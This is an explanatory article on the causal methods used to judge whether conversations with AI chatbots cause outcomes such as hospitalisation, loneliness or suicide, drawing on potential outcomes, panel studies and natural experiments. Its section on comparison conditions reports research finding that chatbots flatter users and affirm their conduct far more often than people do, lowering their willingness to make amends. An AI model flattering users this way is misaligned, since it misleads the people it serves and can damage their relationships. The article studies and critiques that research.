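# Attributing real-world outcomes to individual conversations with AI systems

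## What it means for a conversation to cause an outcome

Attributing an outcome to a conversation with an AI system means judging whether something happened in a person's life because of what the system wrote. People ask these systems about illness, money, law and quarrels, and some of them later recover, make peace, lose their savings or die. Most of the methods for judging whether a conversation caused such an outcome come from communication researchers, economists and epidemiologists, who have long studied how broadcasts, advertisements and drugs affect people.

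In a hypothetical case, Ruth, who is 58, has had a cough and a fever for two days. On a Sunday evening she describes them to a chatbot. It replies that a viral infection is the most likely explanation and recommends rest, fluids and a visit to the doctor if she isn't better in a week. She follows the advice, and by the next Sunday she is in hospital with pneumonia.

### Average effects and single cases

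A health ministry would want to know whether people with symptoms like Ruth's are hospitalized more or less often when they ask a chatbot. Ruth's family would want to know whether she would be in hospital if she had never asked one, and evidence that answers the ministry's question may not answer theirs.

Statisticians define both the effect on one person and the average effect using potential outcomes. Let Y be 1 if Ruth is in hospital within the week and 0 if she is not. Y(1) is the value of Y if she has the conversation, and Y(0) is its value if she does not. The effect on Ruth is Y(1) − Y(0), which equals 1 if the conversation put her in hospital, 0 if it made no difference and −1 if it kept her out. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean of this effect over everyone in her position.

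We can observe only one of the two values for each person. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, write the observed outcome as Y = X·Y(1) + (1 − X)·Y(0), where X is 1 for people with the exposure and 0 for people without it. Ruth had the conversation, so X = 1 and we observe Y(1). We don't observe Y(0), her counterfactual, which is what would have happened to her without the conversation. She cannot repeat the week without the chatbot, and her next cough can't replace that missing observation because it will be a different illness and she has since had pneumonia.

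Researchers can still estimate the average effect of an exposure by comparing people who had it with similar people who did not. Zhang and colleagues call this the study of the "effects of causes" and distinguish it from the study of the "causes of effects". Their example is Alice, who took a drug for three years and developed diabetes. Whether the drug would raise her risk if she took it is a question about the effects of causes and concerns the future, while the question of whether she would have avoided diabetes without it concerns something that has already happened.

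Even a perfect experiment leaves a gap between the two questions. Imagine two populations of 1,000 people with Ruth's symptoms:

| What would happen to each person | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital with or without the chatbot | 50 | 20 |
| In hospital only with the chatbot | 10 | 40 |
| In hospital only without the chatbot | 0 | 30 |
| Out of hospital either way | 940 | 910 |

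In either population, 60 people go into hospital if everyone asks the chatbot, and 50 if nobody does. An experiment of any size would therefore show a risk of 6% with the chatbot and 5% without it in both. But of the 60 patients who asked, 10 in population A and 40 in population B would have stayed out of hospital without the conversation. The probability that this is true of Ruth, which statisticians call the probability of necessity, is one in six if she belongs to population A and two in three if she belongs to population B. The experiment's results can't be used to determine which population she belongs to.

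Population B also contains 30 people whom the chatbot keeps out of hospital, and they have no reason to suspect that they would otherwise have ended up there. When a conversation causes harm, a journalist or a lawyer can find the patient and the stored conversation. An averted harm usually leaves nothing to find, so a collection of cases over-represents harm even before anyone analyses it.

### Why users and non-users differ

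Suppose a health insurer finds that 8% of its members who asked a chatbot about a cough went into hospital, against 5% of members with coughs who did not ask. The gap of three points splits into two parts:

E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1] + { E[Y(0) | X = 1] − E[Y(0) | X = 0] }

The first term on the right is the chatbot's effect on the people who used it. The part in braces is the difference there would have been between the two groups if no one had used a chatbot. If 7% of the users would have gone into hospital anyway, the chatbot accounts for one point of the three-point gap and that difference accounts for the other two, but the insurer sees only the total.

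Confounding is one source of that prior difference. People without a regular doctor may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask, and lacking a doctor raises their risk of hospitalization even without the chatbot. Confounding can also make a harmful chatbot look safe if its users are younger and healthier than other patients.

In reverse causation, the outcome or its early stages bring about the exposure. Ruth's pneumonia may already have begun on the Sunday she typed her question, and people are more likely to ask the worse they feel. Loneliness is a clearer example, because chatbots might change it and it is also a reason to use one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier survey in which student users of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, were lonelier than the average student. The app may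 have made them lonely, or lonely students may have downloaded it, and a single survey can't show which.

People also choose their exposure to AI systems, partly based on what they expect to get from it. This self-selection distorts reports of benefit as much as reports of harm. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and that reviews mentioning it had higher ratings. The apps may get higher ratings because they relieve loneliness, or lonely people may simply be more generous reviewers.

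Random assignment removes the prior difference. If a coin decides who gets the chatbot, then illness, loneliness and the lack of a doctor cannot influence X, and the part of the equation in braces is zero apart from chance. The researcher still has to decide what the participants who don't get the chatbot will do instead.

### Compared with what

Y(0) is the outcome without the exposure, and it depends on what Ruth would have done instead of using the chatbot. She might have called a doctor, searched the web, asked her sister or gone to bed. A doctor who listened to her chest might have caught the pneumonia early, while her sister might have said it was just a cold.

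In his 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the persuasion researcher Ben Tappin argues that this choice of comparison condition can change the sign of an effect as well as its size. His leading example is a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reported three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some got a version instructed to treat their conduct as justified, and the others got one instructed to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (as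 worded in the 2025 preprint of the same title). Participants who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

Tappin accepts the result but disputes what it shows. The result comes from comparing a flattering chatbot with a condemning one, but people in a quarrel more often confide in a spouse, friend or colleague. That person would probably be kinder than a program instructed to disapprove, and might be more flattering than the flattering chatbot. The 49% figure has a similar limit, because the human replies came from Reddit users and advice columnists, who had no relationship to protect.

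With only two groups, the one-point gap could come from flattery raising people's scores, condemnation lowering them, or both. Cheng and colleagues list the missing neutral condition as a limitation and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than seeking no advice at all, but their experiments did not test this. It is even less certain whether the gap amounts to harm. In the two experiments with written scenarios, a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live experiment, participants discussed their own quarrels, of a type chosen to be ambiguous, so some of them may have been right.

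The study is much stronger on the question it was designed to answer. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do, so the experiment is directly relevant to a company choosing between a more and a less flattering model. Tappin acknowledges this and calls the study well designed for that specific purpose.

His other main example is loneliness, where one experiment ran several comparisons side by side. De Freitas and colleagues assigned people at random to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-3, with a human stranger online, on YouTube or doing nothing, and measured their loneliness before and after. The average score fell by 6.8 points in the chatbot group, from 33.5 to 26.8. What that fall is worth depends on the row one reads:

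| Comparison condition | Change in its own loneliness score | Chatbot's effect relative to it | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | +4.9 | −11.7 | −16.5 to −6.9 |
| YouTube | −3.1 | −3.7 | −8.4 to +1.0 |
| Human stranger | −7.1 | +0.4 | −6.2 to +6.9 |

The last two columns are calculated from the averages and test statistics in the paper. The chatbot clearly helped compared with sitting alone. The estimated difference between the chatbot and a stranger is close to zero, but the range is wide enough to include a sizeable difference in either direction. The difference between the falls in the chatbot and YouTube groups could be due to chance, even though only the chatbot group's fall was statistically significant. Checking each group's fall separately is a common shortcut, but it doesn't test whether the groups differ.

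Tappin calls this study "distinctly imperfect", partly because it has no comparison with friends or family and partly because of its exclusions. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people and excluded 305 who failed comprehension checks. Participants answered those checks after their 15 minutes, so excluding people who failed can reintroduce the self-selection that random assignment had removed. The results held when the researchers included the people who had failed the troublesome comprehension question.

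UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and others at the University of British Columbia. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student but only about 2% among those who used the chatbot, the same as in the journal group.

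The comparison condition does not fully explain the difference in results. Tappin mentions another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in which a chatbot did outperform journaling. The two research groups also used different chatbots, participants and lengths of contact. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that the students in the human condition had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have retained conversations from one day to the next. Researchers still disagreed about chatbots and loneliness in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

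The measured effect of a conversation on factual beliefs also depends on what it is compared with. In experiments that Tappin reviews, people who explored crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up better informed than people who looked nothing up, but no better informed than people who searched the web. Results were mixed when the comparison was material written by experts. He makes the same criticism of the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, whose comparison group was on a waiting list. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative systems that lead people to a harmful decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", but as far as he can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify which alternative to use for comparison.

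In his view, no comparison is correct for every purpose, but the right one for measuring the effect of chatbots on society is with what people would otherwise have been doing. Since that differs from person to person, the effect on a population is a weighted average. If a share p₁ of users would otherwise do one thing and a share p₂ another, the total is p₁ × (effect compared with the first) + p₂ × (effect compared with the second), and so on for any other alternatives. By the estimates in the table, if half of all users would otherwise sit alone and half would talk to someone, the chatbot lowers loneliness by 5.7 points. If nine in ten would talk to someone, the reduction is less than one point. This assumes that the chatbot works equally well for both groups, which is doubtful, since people with nobody to call may respond quite differently from people with friends.

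Hardly anyone knows those shares. Tappin concedes that they are hard to measure, because digital records miss what people do offline and people's memories of what they would have done are unreliable. He also acknowledges that the basic point is not new, that much of the evidence concerns models a year or two old, and that the alternatives change as chatbots spread. For example, the friend someone might have called may also be using a chatbot. People with no exposure to chatbots are becoming scarce, and Nautilus reports that one researcher, Gilbert, thinks it would be unethical to keep people away from a technology for a long randomised trial.

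### What counts as the exposure

The exposure, X, must be defined as carefully as the outcome without it, Y(0). If Ruth's exposure is the one reply that recommended rest, the alternative is the same conversation with a different reply, perhaps one that urged her to see a doctor the next morning. If it is the whole conversation, the alternative is a Sunday evening without it. If she has used the chatbot for months, the exposure could be the habit. She may have stopped calling her doctor in the spring, in which case deleting one conversation in November changes little, because she would have stayed at home anyway. The exposure could also be the model version, in which case the question is whether people who asked in the week after an update fared differently from people who would have put the same questions to the older model.

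The answers can differ. A person can get a bad reply even though their habit of using the system has done them good, and a new version can reduce hospital stays overall while giving Ruth worse advice than the old one would have.

The experiments on sycophancy and loneliness vary different exposures, which is one more reason not to pool them. The live sycophancy experiment varied the model's behaviour. Because everyone in it talked to a chatbot, it has no bearing on whether to use one. De Freitas and colleagues varied 15 minutes of contact and asked about loneliness immediately afterwards, while Li's students had two weeks of contact. The same product could relieve loneliness right after 15 minutes of use and still leave it unchanged after two weeks.

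### The arithmetic of coincidence

When enough people use something, some terrible events will follow its use by chance alone. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot every week and 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Then 90,000 users would die by suicide each year, or about 1,700 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

Both inputs are still reasonable, though the number of users is now somewhat low. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, puts the figure at about 1.2 billion in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the World Health Organization's age-adjusted suicide rate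 for 2021 as 8.9 per 100,000. With 1.2 billion users and that rate, the expected number of suicides among users rises to about 2,050 a week.

ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world, however. Regional suicide rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 people a year in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). Applied to 1.2 billion people, those rates give about 920 to 2,650 deaths a week. If distress leads people to chatbots, the true number among users could be higher than their countries' rates imply, even if the chatbot had no effect.

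The fact that someone used ChatGPT in the week before their death is not evidence that a conversation caused it, because anyone who uses ChatGPT every week has had a conversation in the seven days before any given date. Evidence may instead come from what the person and the chatbot wrote to each other.

An estimate of a chatbot's benefits, like an estimate of its harms, has to exclude outcomes that would have happened anyway. Most coughs clear up within a few weeks whatever anyone advises, so a chatbot that answers a million questions about coughs will have many grateful users whom it did not cure.

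This arithmetic doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised or lowered the risk of suicide among weekly users by 5%, about 100 more or fewer people would die each week. A simple count of deaths would not reveal either change, because the baseline could lie anywhere between 920 and 2,650.

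## Panel studies of media exposure

A panel study can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. If the same people answer the same questions again a few months later, researchers can see whose loneliness changed and what those people had been doing beforehand. Communication researchers have run panel studies since the 1940 American presidential election, and most of what they know about the method's weaknesses comes from arguments about newspapers and television.

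### Voters in Erie County

In May 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, began following voters in Erie County, Ohio, to find out how people decide whom to vote for. Their interviewers visited every fourth house and recruited about 3,000 people, from whom the researchers drew four matched groups of 600. They interviewed one group, the panel, every month until the election in November. They interviewed each of the other three, the control groups, only once more, in July, August or October.

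Monthly questioning can change the people who answer, an effect known as panel conditioning. Someone who expects the interviewer back in four weeks may read more about the campaign or make up their mind sooner. The researchers checked for this by comparing the panel's answers with those of a control group in the same month, and the differences were mostly small.

A panel also reveals movement that separate polls would miss. If a tenth of voters switch from the Democrats to the Republicans and another tenth switch the other way, two polls of different people show no change. Erie County had little movement of this sort. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet reported in *The People's Choice* (1944) that only 8% of the panel switched from one party to the other between May and October. Just over half kept their original intention. Another 14% had been undecided and then chose the party that people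 of their class, religion and place of residence usually supported.

The people who followed the campaign most closely had mostly made up their minds already, and they tended to see and hear more of their own side's message than of the other side's. Joseph Klapper reviewed this and two decades of similar research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He concluded that the media seldom change people's minds on their own. Their influence passes through people's existing opinions, their families and friends, and their choice of what to read, and it usually reinforces what people already think. This became known as the minimal-effects view.

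The interviews cannot show that the campaign reinforced voters' intentions. A man who intended to vote Republican in May and still did in October might have wavered without his Republican newspaper, or he might have voted the same way without reading anything. His answers would be the same in both cases, and the panel included no comparable voters whom the campaign had not reached. Similarly, if a chatbot user's mood stays level for a year, the chatbot may have prevented a decline or had no effect.

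### Bartels and the 1980 campaign

Political scientists kept finding little evidence that news coverage moved votes, though campaign managers continued to act as if it did. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, called the state of this research "one of the most notable embarrassments of modern social science" and argued that poor measurement was partly responsible.

Bartels reanalysed a national panel survey from the 1980 presidential race between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. Interviewers questioned 1,008 people in January and February, and 758 of them also took part in June and September. Respondents said how often they watched the evening network news, on a four-step scale from less than weekly to every evening, and whether they regularly read a daily newspaper. They also gave 37 opinions about the candidates and the issues, which Bartels converted to scales from 0 to 100. For each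 opinion, he estimated how far heavy viewers had moved between interviews compared with light viewers, after adjusting for their earlier opinion, party loyalty, age, education and race.

The most and least frequent viewers differed by an average of about 3 points in their overall ratings of the candidates and their beliefs about where the candidates stood on the issues, and by about 6 points in their judgements of the candidates' competence and of Carter's record. Newspaper effects were about half as large. Bartels thought these effects impressive given how little campaign coverage there was. A faithful viewer of *The CBS Evening News* from January to October saw about 15½ hours on the campaign, about ten of which were about who was ahead. Ordinary regression, which assumes that survey answers contain no error, generally understated the media effects, sometimes by as much as half.

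However, most of the separate estimates were imprecise. For television, their standard errors (a measure of how far an estimate typically strays by chance) averaged almost 4 points. The averages of 3 to 6 points also reflect the size of the effects regardless of direction. Even if television had changed nobody's opinions, estimates with a standard error of 4 points would have an average size of about 3.2 points, so the lower end of the range is weak evidence of any effect.

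Bartels had firmer evidence where he could combine several questions about the same quality. Between June and September, ratings of Reagan's competence fell by about 10 points among regular viewers relative to non-viewers, with a standard error of about 3, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But several other combined ratings barely moved, and some effects in the spring ran in the opposite direction to those in the summer. His results support the claim that television occasionally has strong effects within a campaign, rather than the broader claim that it generally sways voters.

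The reanalysis also made opinions look more settled. Ordinary regression implied that more than 80% of what shaped people's September opinions was new since February. After correction, the share was only a little more than a third. Television may have helped to form the rest in earlier years, but a panel that starts in February can't detect those effects because they are already part of everyone's first answer.

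Panels of chatbot users have the same limitation when they recruit people who have used chatbots for years. Some evidence suggests that long use matters. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people gave up ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those with older accounts.

### How three waves separate error from change

Random mistakes in people's answers make an exposure look weaker than it is. Let X be how much someone really watches and W = X + e what they report, where e is a random error unrelated to anything else. If each unit of X raises the outcome Y by b, a regression of Y on the reported figure W finds

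Cov(W, Y) / Var(W) = b × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(e)]

The fraction on the right is the reliability of the measure, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Bartels estimated it at .75 for television and .78 for newspapers. At a reliability of .75, a true effect of 6 points would show up as 6 × .75 = 4.5 points. A researcher who knows the reliability can recover the true effect by dividing 4.5 by .75.

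Estimating the reliability of people's answers takes at least three interviews. If answers in February and June correlate at .75, people may have answered carelessly, or their viewing may really have changed. A third interview can distinguish the two because errors don't build up over time and real changes usually do. If the correlation is .75 between any two of the three interviews, including the first and last, the extra months made no difference, which suggests that habits stayed the same and the disagreement is error. If neighbouring interviews correlate at .80 and the first and third at only .64 (.80 × .80), people's viewing has been changing steadily and the answers may contain no error at all.

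The sociologist David Heise turned this reasoning into a formula in 1969:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second waves, and so on. *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* (Long, 2025) gives an example in which neighbouring waves correlate at .65 and the first and third at .60. The reliability is then .65 × .65 / .60, or about .70, and the correlation between people's true exposure in neighbouring waves is about .92.

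Correcting for measurement error makes an estimate larger but not more certain. *Three Virtues of Panel Data for the Analysis of Campaign Effects*, Bartels's later summary of the 1980 results, reports that the correction increased the average television effect by half but also raised the average standard error from just under 3 points to just under 4.

When a regression includes several imperfect measures, measurement error can inflate an estimated effect as well as shrink it. The uncorrected analysis overstated the influence of party loyalty by more than 50% on average, partly because it attributed to loyalty some of the influence of earlier opinions, which the survey had measured badly.

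This is a serious problem for research on chatbots and loneliness, where earlier loneliness is the most important control. Chatbot use might correlate at .3 with loneliness because lonely people seek chatbots out, even if chatbots have no effect and nobody's underlying loneliness changes over a year. In that case, controlling for a perfect measure of loneliness at the start of the year would remove the whole difference between users and non-users, but a measure with a reliability of .6 would remove only part of it. People one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would then appear to end the year about a tenth of a standard deviation lonelier than their starting score predicts, which is as large as many published effects.

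### Whether people can report their own exposure

These corrections assume that errors are random and unrelated from one interview to the next. *The Challenge of Measuring Media Exposure* (Prior, 2013) gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. In a large survey during the 2008 election, 34% to 35% of respondents said they regularly watched Fox News, which the survey defined as at least once a month. Nielsen, a company that meters television sets, found that about 10% of adults watched the channel for an hour or more over two weeks in April, and 13% in October. Even counting everyone who watched six minutes in a month, the share is no higher than 30%.

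Survey respondents apparently can't recall how often they watch the news, so they guess from how interested they are in politics. They don't seem to exaggerate mainly to look like good citizens. *Debating How to Measure Media Exposure in Surveys* (Goldman and Warren, 2020) describes experiments by Prior in which respondents overreported just as much when given more time to think, but less when told that most people don't watch the news. This error causes confounding because interest in politics also affects what people know and how they vote.

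The figures that Prior criticised came from *Televised Exposure to Politics* (2013), in which Dilliplane, Goldman and Mutz used a new kind of question. They showed respondents a list of 49 programmes and asked them to tick the ones they watched regularly. They reasoned that recognising a title is easier than adding up hours of "news", a word that people understand differently. Among 12,081 people who answered in three waves, the reliability of the total score was between .79 and .84, depending on how the researchers weighted the programmes. People who started watching more of the programmes also learned more about the candidates' positions.

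Prior objects that the list measures how many programmes someone watches rather than how much they watch. A person who sees two programmes once a month scores higher than a person who sees one every day. He also argues that high reliability does not show that answers are accurate, because someone who reports twice their actual viewing in every interview is perfectly consistent, and Heise's formula counts consistent exaggeration as accuracy.

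Goldman and Warren reply that the number of programmes and the hours watched rise together in Dutch data from metered televisions, and that Nielsen's figures have gaps, such as viewing outside the home. Goldman helped to design the list, so their review is not neutral, but the Dutch finding answers the first objection, though not the second. Steady exaggeration matters less in a study of changes within the same person, but the comparison between heavy and light viewers still depends on who exaggerates.

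In a 2019 meta-analysis of 33 three-wave panels, which Long describes, Michael Scharkow found that media use had a stability of about .9 after he corrected for measurement error. If that is right, the people who watch most this year are nearly always the ones who watched most last year, so a panel has little real change from which to estimate effects. With a stability of .92, as in Long's example, only about 15% of the variation in people's true exposure is new since the previous wave, and most of the change in their answers would be noise.

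Long suspects that such figures are too high. Heise's formula assumes that this year's habits depend directly only on last year's, not on those of the year before that. When that assumption fails, as it does in the data that Dilliplane and colleagues used, the formula counts real change as error. If the reliability in Long's example were really .90, the same correlation of .65 would imply a stability of .72, and about half of the variation in exposure would be new. Long offers no simple replacement for the formula and concludes that the true stability is uncertain.

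Panel studies of chatbot users have so far relied mainly on participants' memory to measure how much they use chatbots. Stored chat logs could replace memory as the measure.

### Cross-lagged and within-person models

Measuring an attitude before the outcome can change the explanation of that outcome. When Ross Perot ran for president as an independent in 1992, voters who distrusted the government were more likely to support him, and commentators thought that distrust explained his success. Bartels recounts how John Zaller and Mark Hunt checked this with a panel. When they replaced the 1992 measure of distrust with one taken from the same people in 1990, its coefficient fell from .36 to −.01. Perot's supporters had probably picked up their distrust from the campaign.

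The cross-lagged panel model applies this principle in both directions at once. With loneliness L and chatbot use C in two waves, it consists of two regressions:

L₂ = a × L₁ + b × C₁ + error

C₂ = c × C₁ + d × L₁ + error

The coefficient b shows whether heavier users become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict, and d shows whether lonelier people later use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict. If d is large and b is near zero, loneliness probably leads to chatbot use rather than the reverse.

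Ellen Hamaker, Rebecca Kuiper and Raoul Grasman showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (2015) that b and d can be badly misleading when people differ in lasting ways. Suppose Anna is a lonely person who talks to a chatbot most evenings, and Ben is neither lonely nor interested in chatbots. Both have better and worse months, but the chatbot has no effect on either. Anna's loneliness score in one wave is an imperfect guide to her usual level, since she may have answered in a good month. Her heavy chatbot use is another clue that she is usually lonely, so it helps to predict her next score, and a researcher using the model would wrongly conclude that the chatbot made her lonelier. This is the noisy control problem again, except that the noise comes from Anna's good months instead of careless answers.

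Their alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, splits each score into three parts: the average for everyone in that wave, the person's lasting difference from that average, and a temporary deviation from the person's own usual level. It then estimates the cross-lagged effects only from the temporary deviations. For Anna, b now measures whether she is lonelier than usual after a period in which she used the chatbot more than usual. The model needs at least three waves, because two scores are too few to separate lasting differences from temporary deviations.

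Associations with screen use shrank when researchers separated differences between people from changes within each person. Amy Orben, Tobias Dienlin and Andrew Przybylski did this with yearly surveys of 12,672 British 10- to 15-year-olds in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (2019). Teenagers who used social media more than their peers were somewhat less satisfied with their lives. But when a teenager's use rose above its usual level, later satisfaction changed very little, and the result varied with gender and with the researchers' choice of analysis.

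Matti Vuorre and colleagues also avoided self-reported exposure in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022). They obtained recorded playing times for 38,935 players of seven games and surveyed them up to three times over six weeks. They estimated that someone would have to play about ten hours a day more than usual to notice a difference in well-being.

Within-person models also help settle what to compare chatbot use with, because they compare Anna's months of heavier use with her months of lighter use, when she was doing whatever she normally does instead. But they discard lasting differences. If years of chatbot use had made Anna permanently lonelier, the increase would be counted as part of her usual level and would not appear in the estimate.

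Panel studies don't remove confounding by factors that change over time. Goldman and Warren consider this a minor problem in research on news, because few things shift a person's viewing and political knowledge at the same time. The problem is more serious in research on chatbots, because a breakup or the start of a depression can make someone lonelier and also give them a reason to talk to a chatbot. Comparing that person with their own past doesn't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the breakup or depression.

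### Panel studies of chatbot users

Three panel studies published in 2026 tracked both people's chatbot use and their loneliness or well-being: *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn), *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues), and *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu).

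| Panel | Participants | Waves | Completed every wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | Adults in the UK, US, Canada and Australia | Four, four months apart | 979 of 2,149 |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | US users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters | Two, about a year apart | 439 of 1,182 |
| Hu | Students at four vocational colleges in China | Three, about eight weeks apart | 1,200 of 1,500 |

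Folk and Dunn found links in both directions between social chatbot use and emotional isolation. In each wave, they asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for company or advice on life decisions, and 26% to 30% had done so. Hedrih (2026) writes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social use four months later. People whose use had increased also tended to feel more isolated in the following survey.

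Folk and Dunn found the second link, from chatbot use to loneliness, only when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling significantly more disconnected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that a few months of chatbot use would affect passing feelings of isolation before it affected someone's settled view of their social life.

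That is plausible, but measurement error could produce the same pattern. A single question is usually a noisier measure than a broad scale, so controlling for earlier loneliness with it removes less of the prior difference between users and non-users. A false effect of chatbots would therefore be more likely to appear with the single question than with the broad scale. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning that they did not commit to them in advance.

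The researchers also asked about major life events, including moves, breakups and new babies. People tended to feel less connected after a breakup, but they didn't use chatbots more, which makes breakups an unlikely explanation for the main finding. A list of events is less useful for ruling out changes that have no date, such as a slowly developing depression or a fading friendship.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured how intensively people used Character.AI, how far they treated it as a companion and how much they confided in it. None of these three measures of involvement predicted well-being a year later once the researchers controlled for well-being at the start and involvement at the end. The coefficients were between −0.03 and −0.04 and not statistically significant. The paper's title nevertheless states that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being". The support for this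 is indirect. People who were heavily involved at the start tended to be heavily involved at the end, and those heavily involved at the end had lower well-being. The indirect effects were −0.02 to −0.03.

The second step of that route links two answers from the same survey, so it can't show which came first. People may turn to Character.AI because they have had a bad year. Zaller and Hunt exposed the same weakness in the explanation of Perot's support, and here too the earlier measurement failed to predict the outcome directly. The earlier measurement is not conclusive either, because about half of the original participants had already used the app for more than a year, so any early harm or benefit would be part of their starting well-being.

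The same difficulty affects the proposed mechanism, which is that time with chatbots displaces time with people. People who were more heavily involved with chatbots at the end of the year tended to spend less time with others (coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17), and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked about time with others only in the final survey, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen. Because the remaining association between chatbots and well-being was no longer statistically significant, they conclude that time with others "mainly explained" the link. By their own coefficients, it accounts for less than a third. For intensity of use, the association through time with others is about −0.02, and the remaining association is −0.06.

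Nearly 63% of participants did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had lower well-being at the start and had used the app less intensively. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model of who returns, but the adjustment can't account for unmeasured reasons for not returning. If heavy users who were thriving left for different reasons from heavy users who were struggling, estimates based on the remaining 439 people could be too high or too low.

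Hu's results were more favourable to chatbots, but only in part. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second wave were less lonely in the third than their earlier answers predicted. They also became more anxious about social situations, and this anxiety predicted greater loneliness. The link between chatbot support and lower loneliness was significant only among students who felt well supported by family and friends at the start.

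Hu's study measured exposure as a feeling of support, not hours of use. Two students can use the same chatbot equally often and feel differently about it, and a hopeful temperament could make one of them feel more supported and also become less lonely. Hu controlled for earlier loneliness, anxiety and depressive symptoms but used the traditional cross-lagged model, so lasting differences in temperament may still affect the estimates. Hu describes the results as predictive associations, not evidence of what happens within a person. The results don't directly contradict Folk and Dunn's because the two studies measured different exposures over different periods.

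The interval between surveys limits which effects these panels could detect. If a conversation lifts someone's mood for an evening, a survey four months later will probably miss it. If loneliness leads someone to use a chatbot within days, both changes fall between the same two surveys, and the data won't show which came first. Ruth's conversation and her admission to hospital were a week apart. In a panel with four months between surveys, she would report both at the same time, along with everything else that had happened to her since the previous survey.

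## Natural experiments with television, radio and social media

If someone goes through a breakup and starts using a chatbot around the same time, comparing them with their own past does not show which one made them lonelier. A natural experiment can avoid this problem if people's access to a medium depends on something unrelated to the rest of their lives, such as which cable company serves their town or whether a hill stands between their village and a radio transmitter. Economists have used such differences in access to estimate how television, radio and social media affect votes, births, violence and mental health.

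### Fox News and the cable companies

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996, a month before a presidential election. Its political coverage was well to the right of the other main television news. By the November 2000 presidential election, cable companies carried it in about a fifth of American towns. Most towns had only one cable company, each company had room for a limited number of channels, and companies in neighbouring towns added Fox News in different years. Whether a town got the channel depended a lot on business deals. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed with Fox News early, carried it in 32.5% of the towns it served, while Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%.

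In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the Republican share of the two-party vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns. It rose by 5.9 percentage points in towns with Fox News and by 7.1 points in towns without it. The two groups were not directly comparable, because the towns with Fox News were larger and more urban, and their cable systems had nearly twice as many channels. The researchers therefore adjusted for demographics and cable system size, gave more weight to towns with more voters, and compared only towns in the same area. With these adjustments, the Republican share rose by 0.4 points more in towns with Fox News than in other towns in the same congressional district, and by 0.7 points more than in others in the same county.

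This estimates the channel's effect only if the towns would otherwise have changed in the same way. DellaVigna and Kaplan checked this with placebo tests, which look for an effect where there cannot be one. Towns that got Fox News between 2000 and 2003 had shown no unusual change between 1996 and 2000, and the estimate is precise enough to be reassuring. The tests on elections before the channel existed are weaker. Fewer than half the towns had usable data, and the estimate for 1988 to 1992 has a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.8 points, which includes differences as large as the supposed effect.

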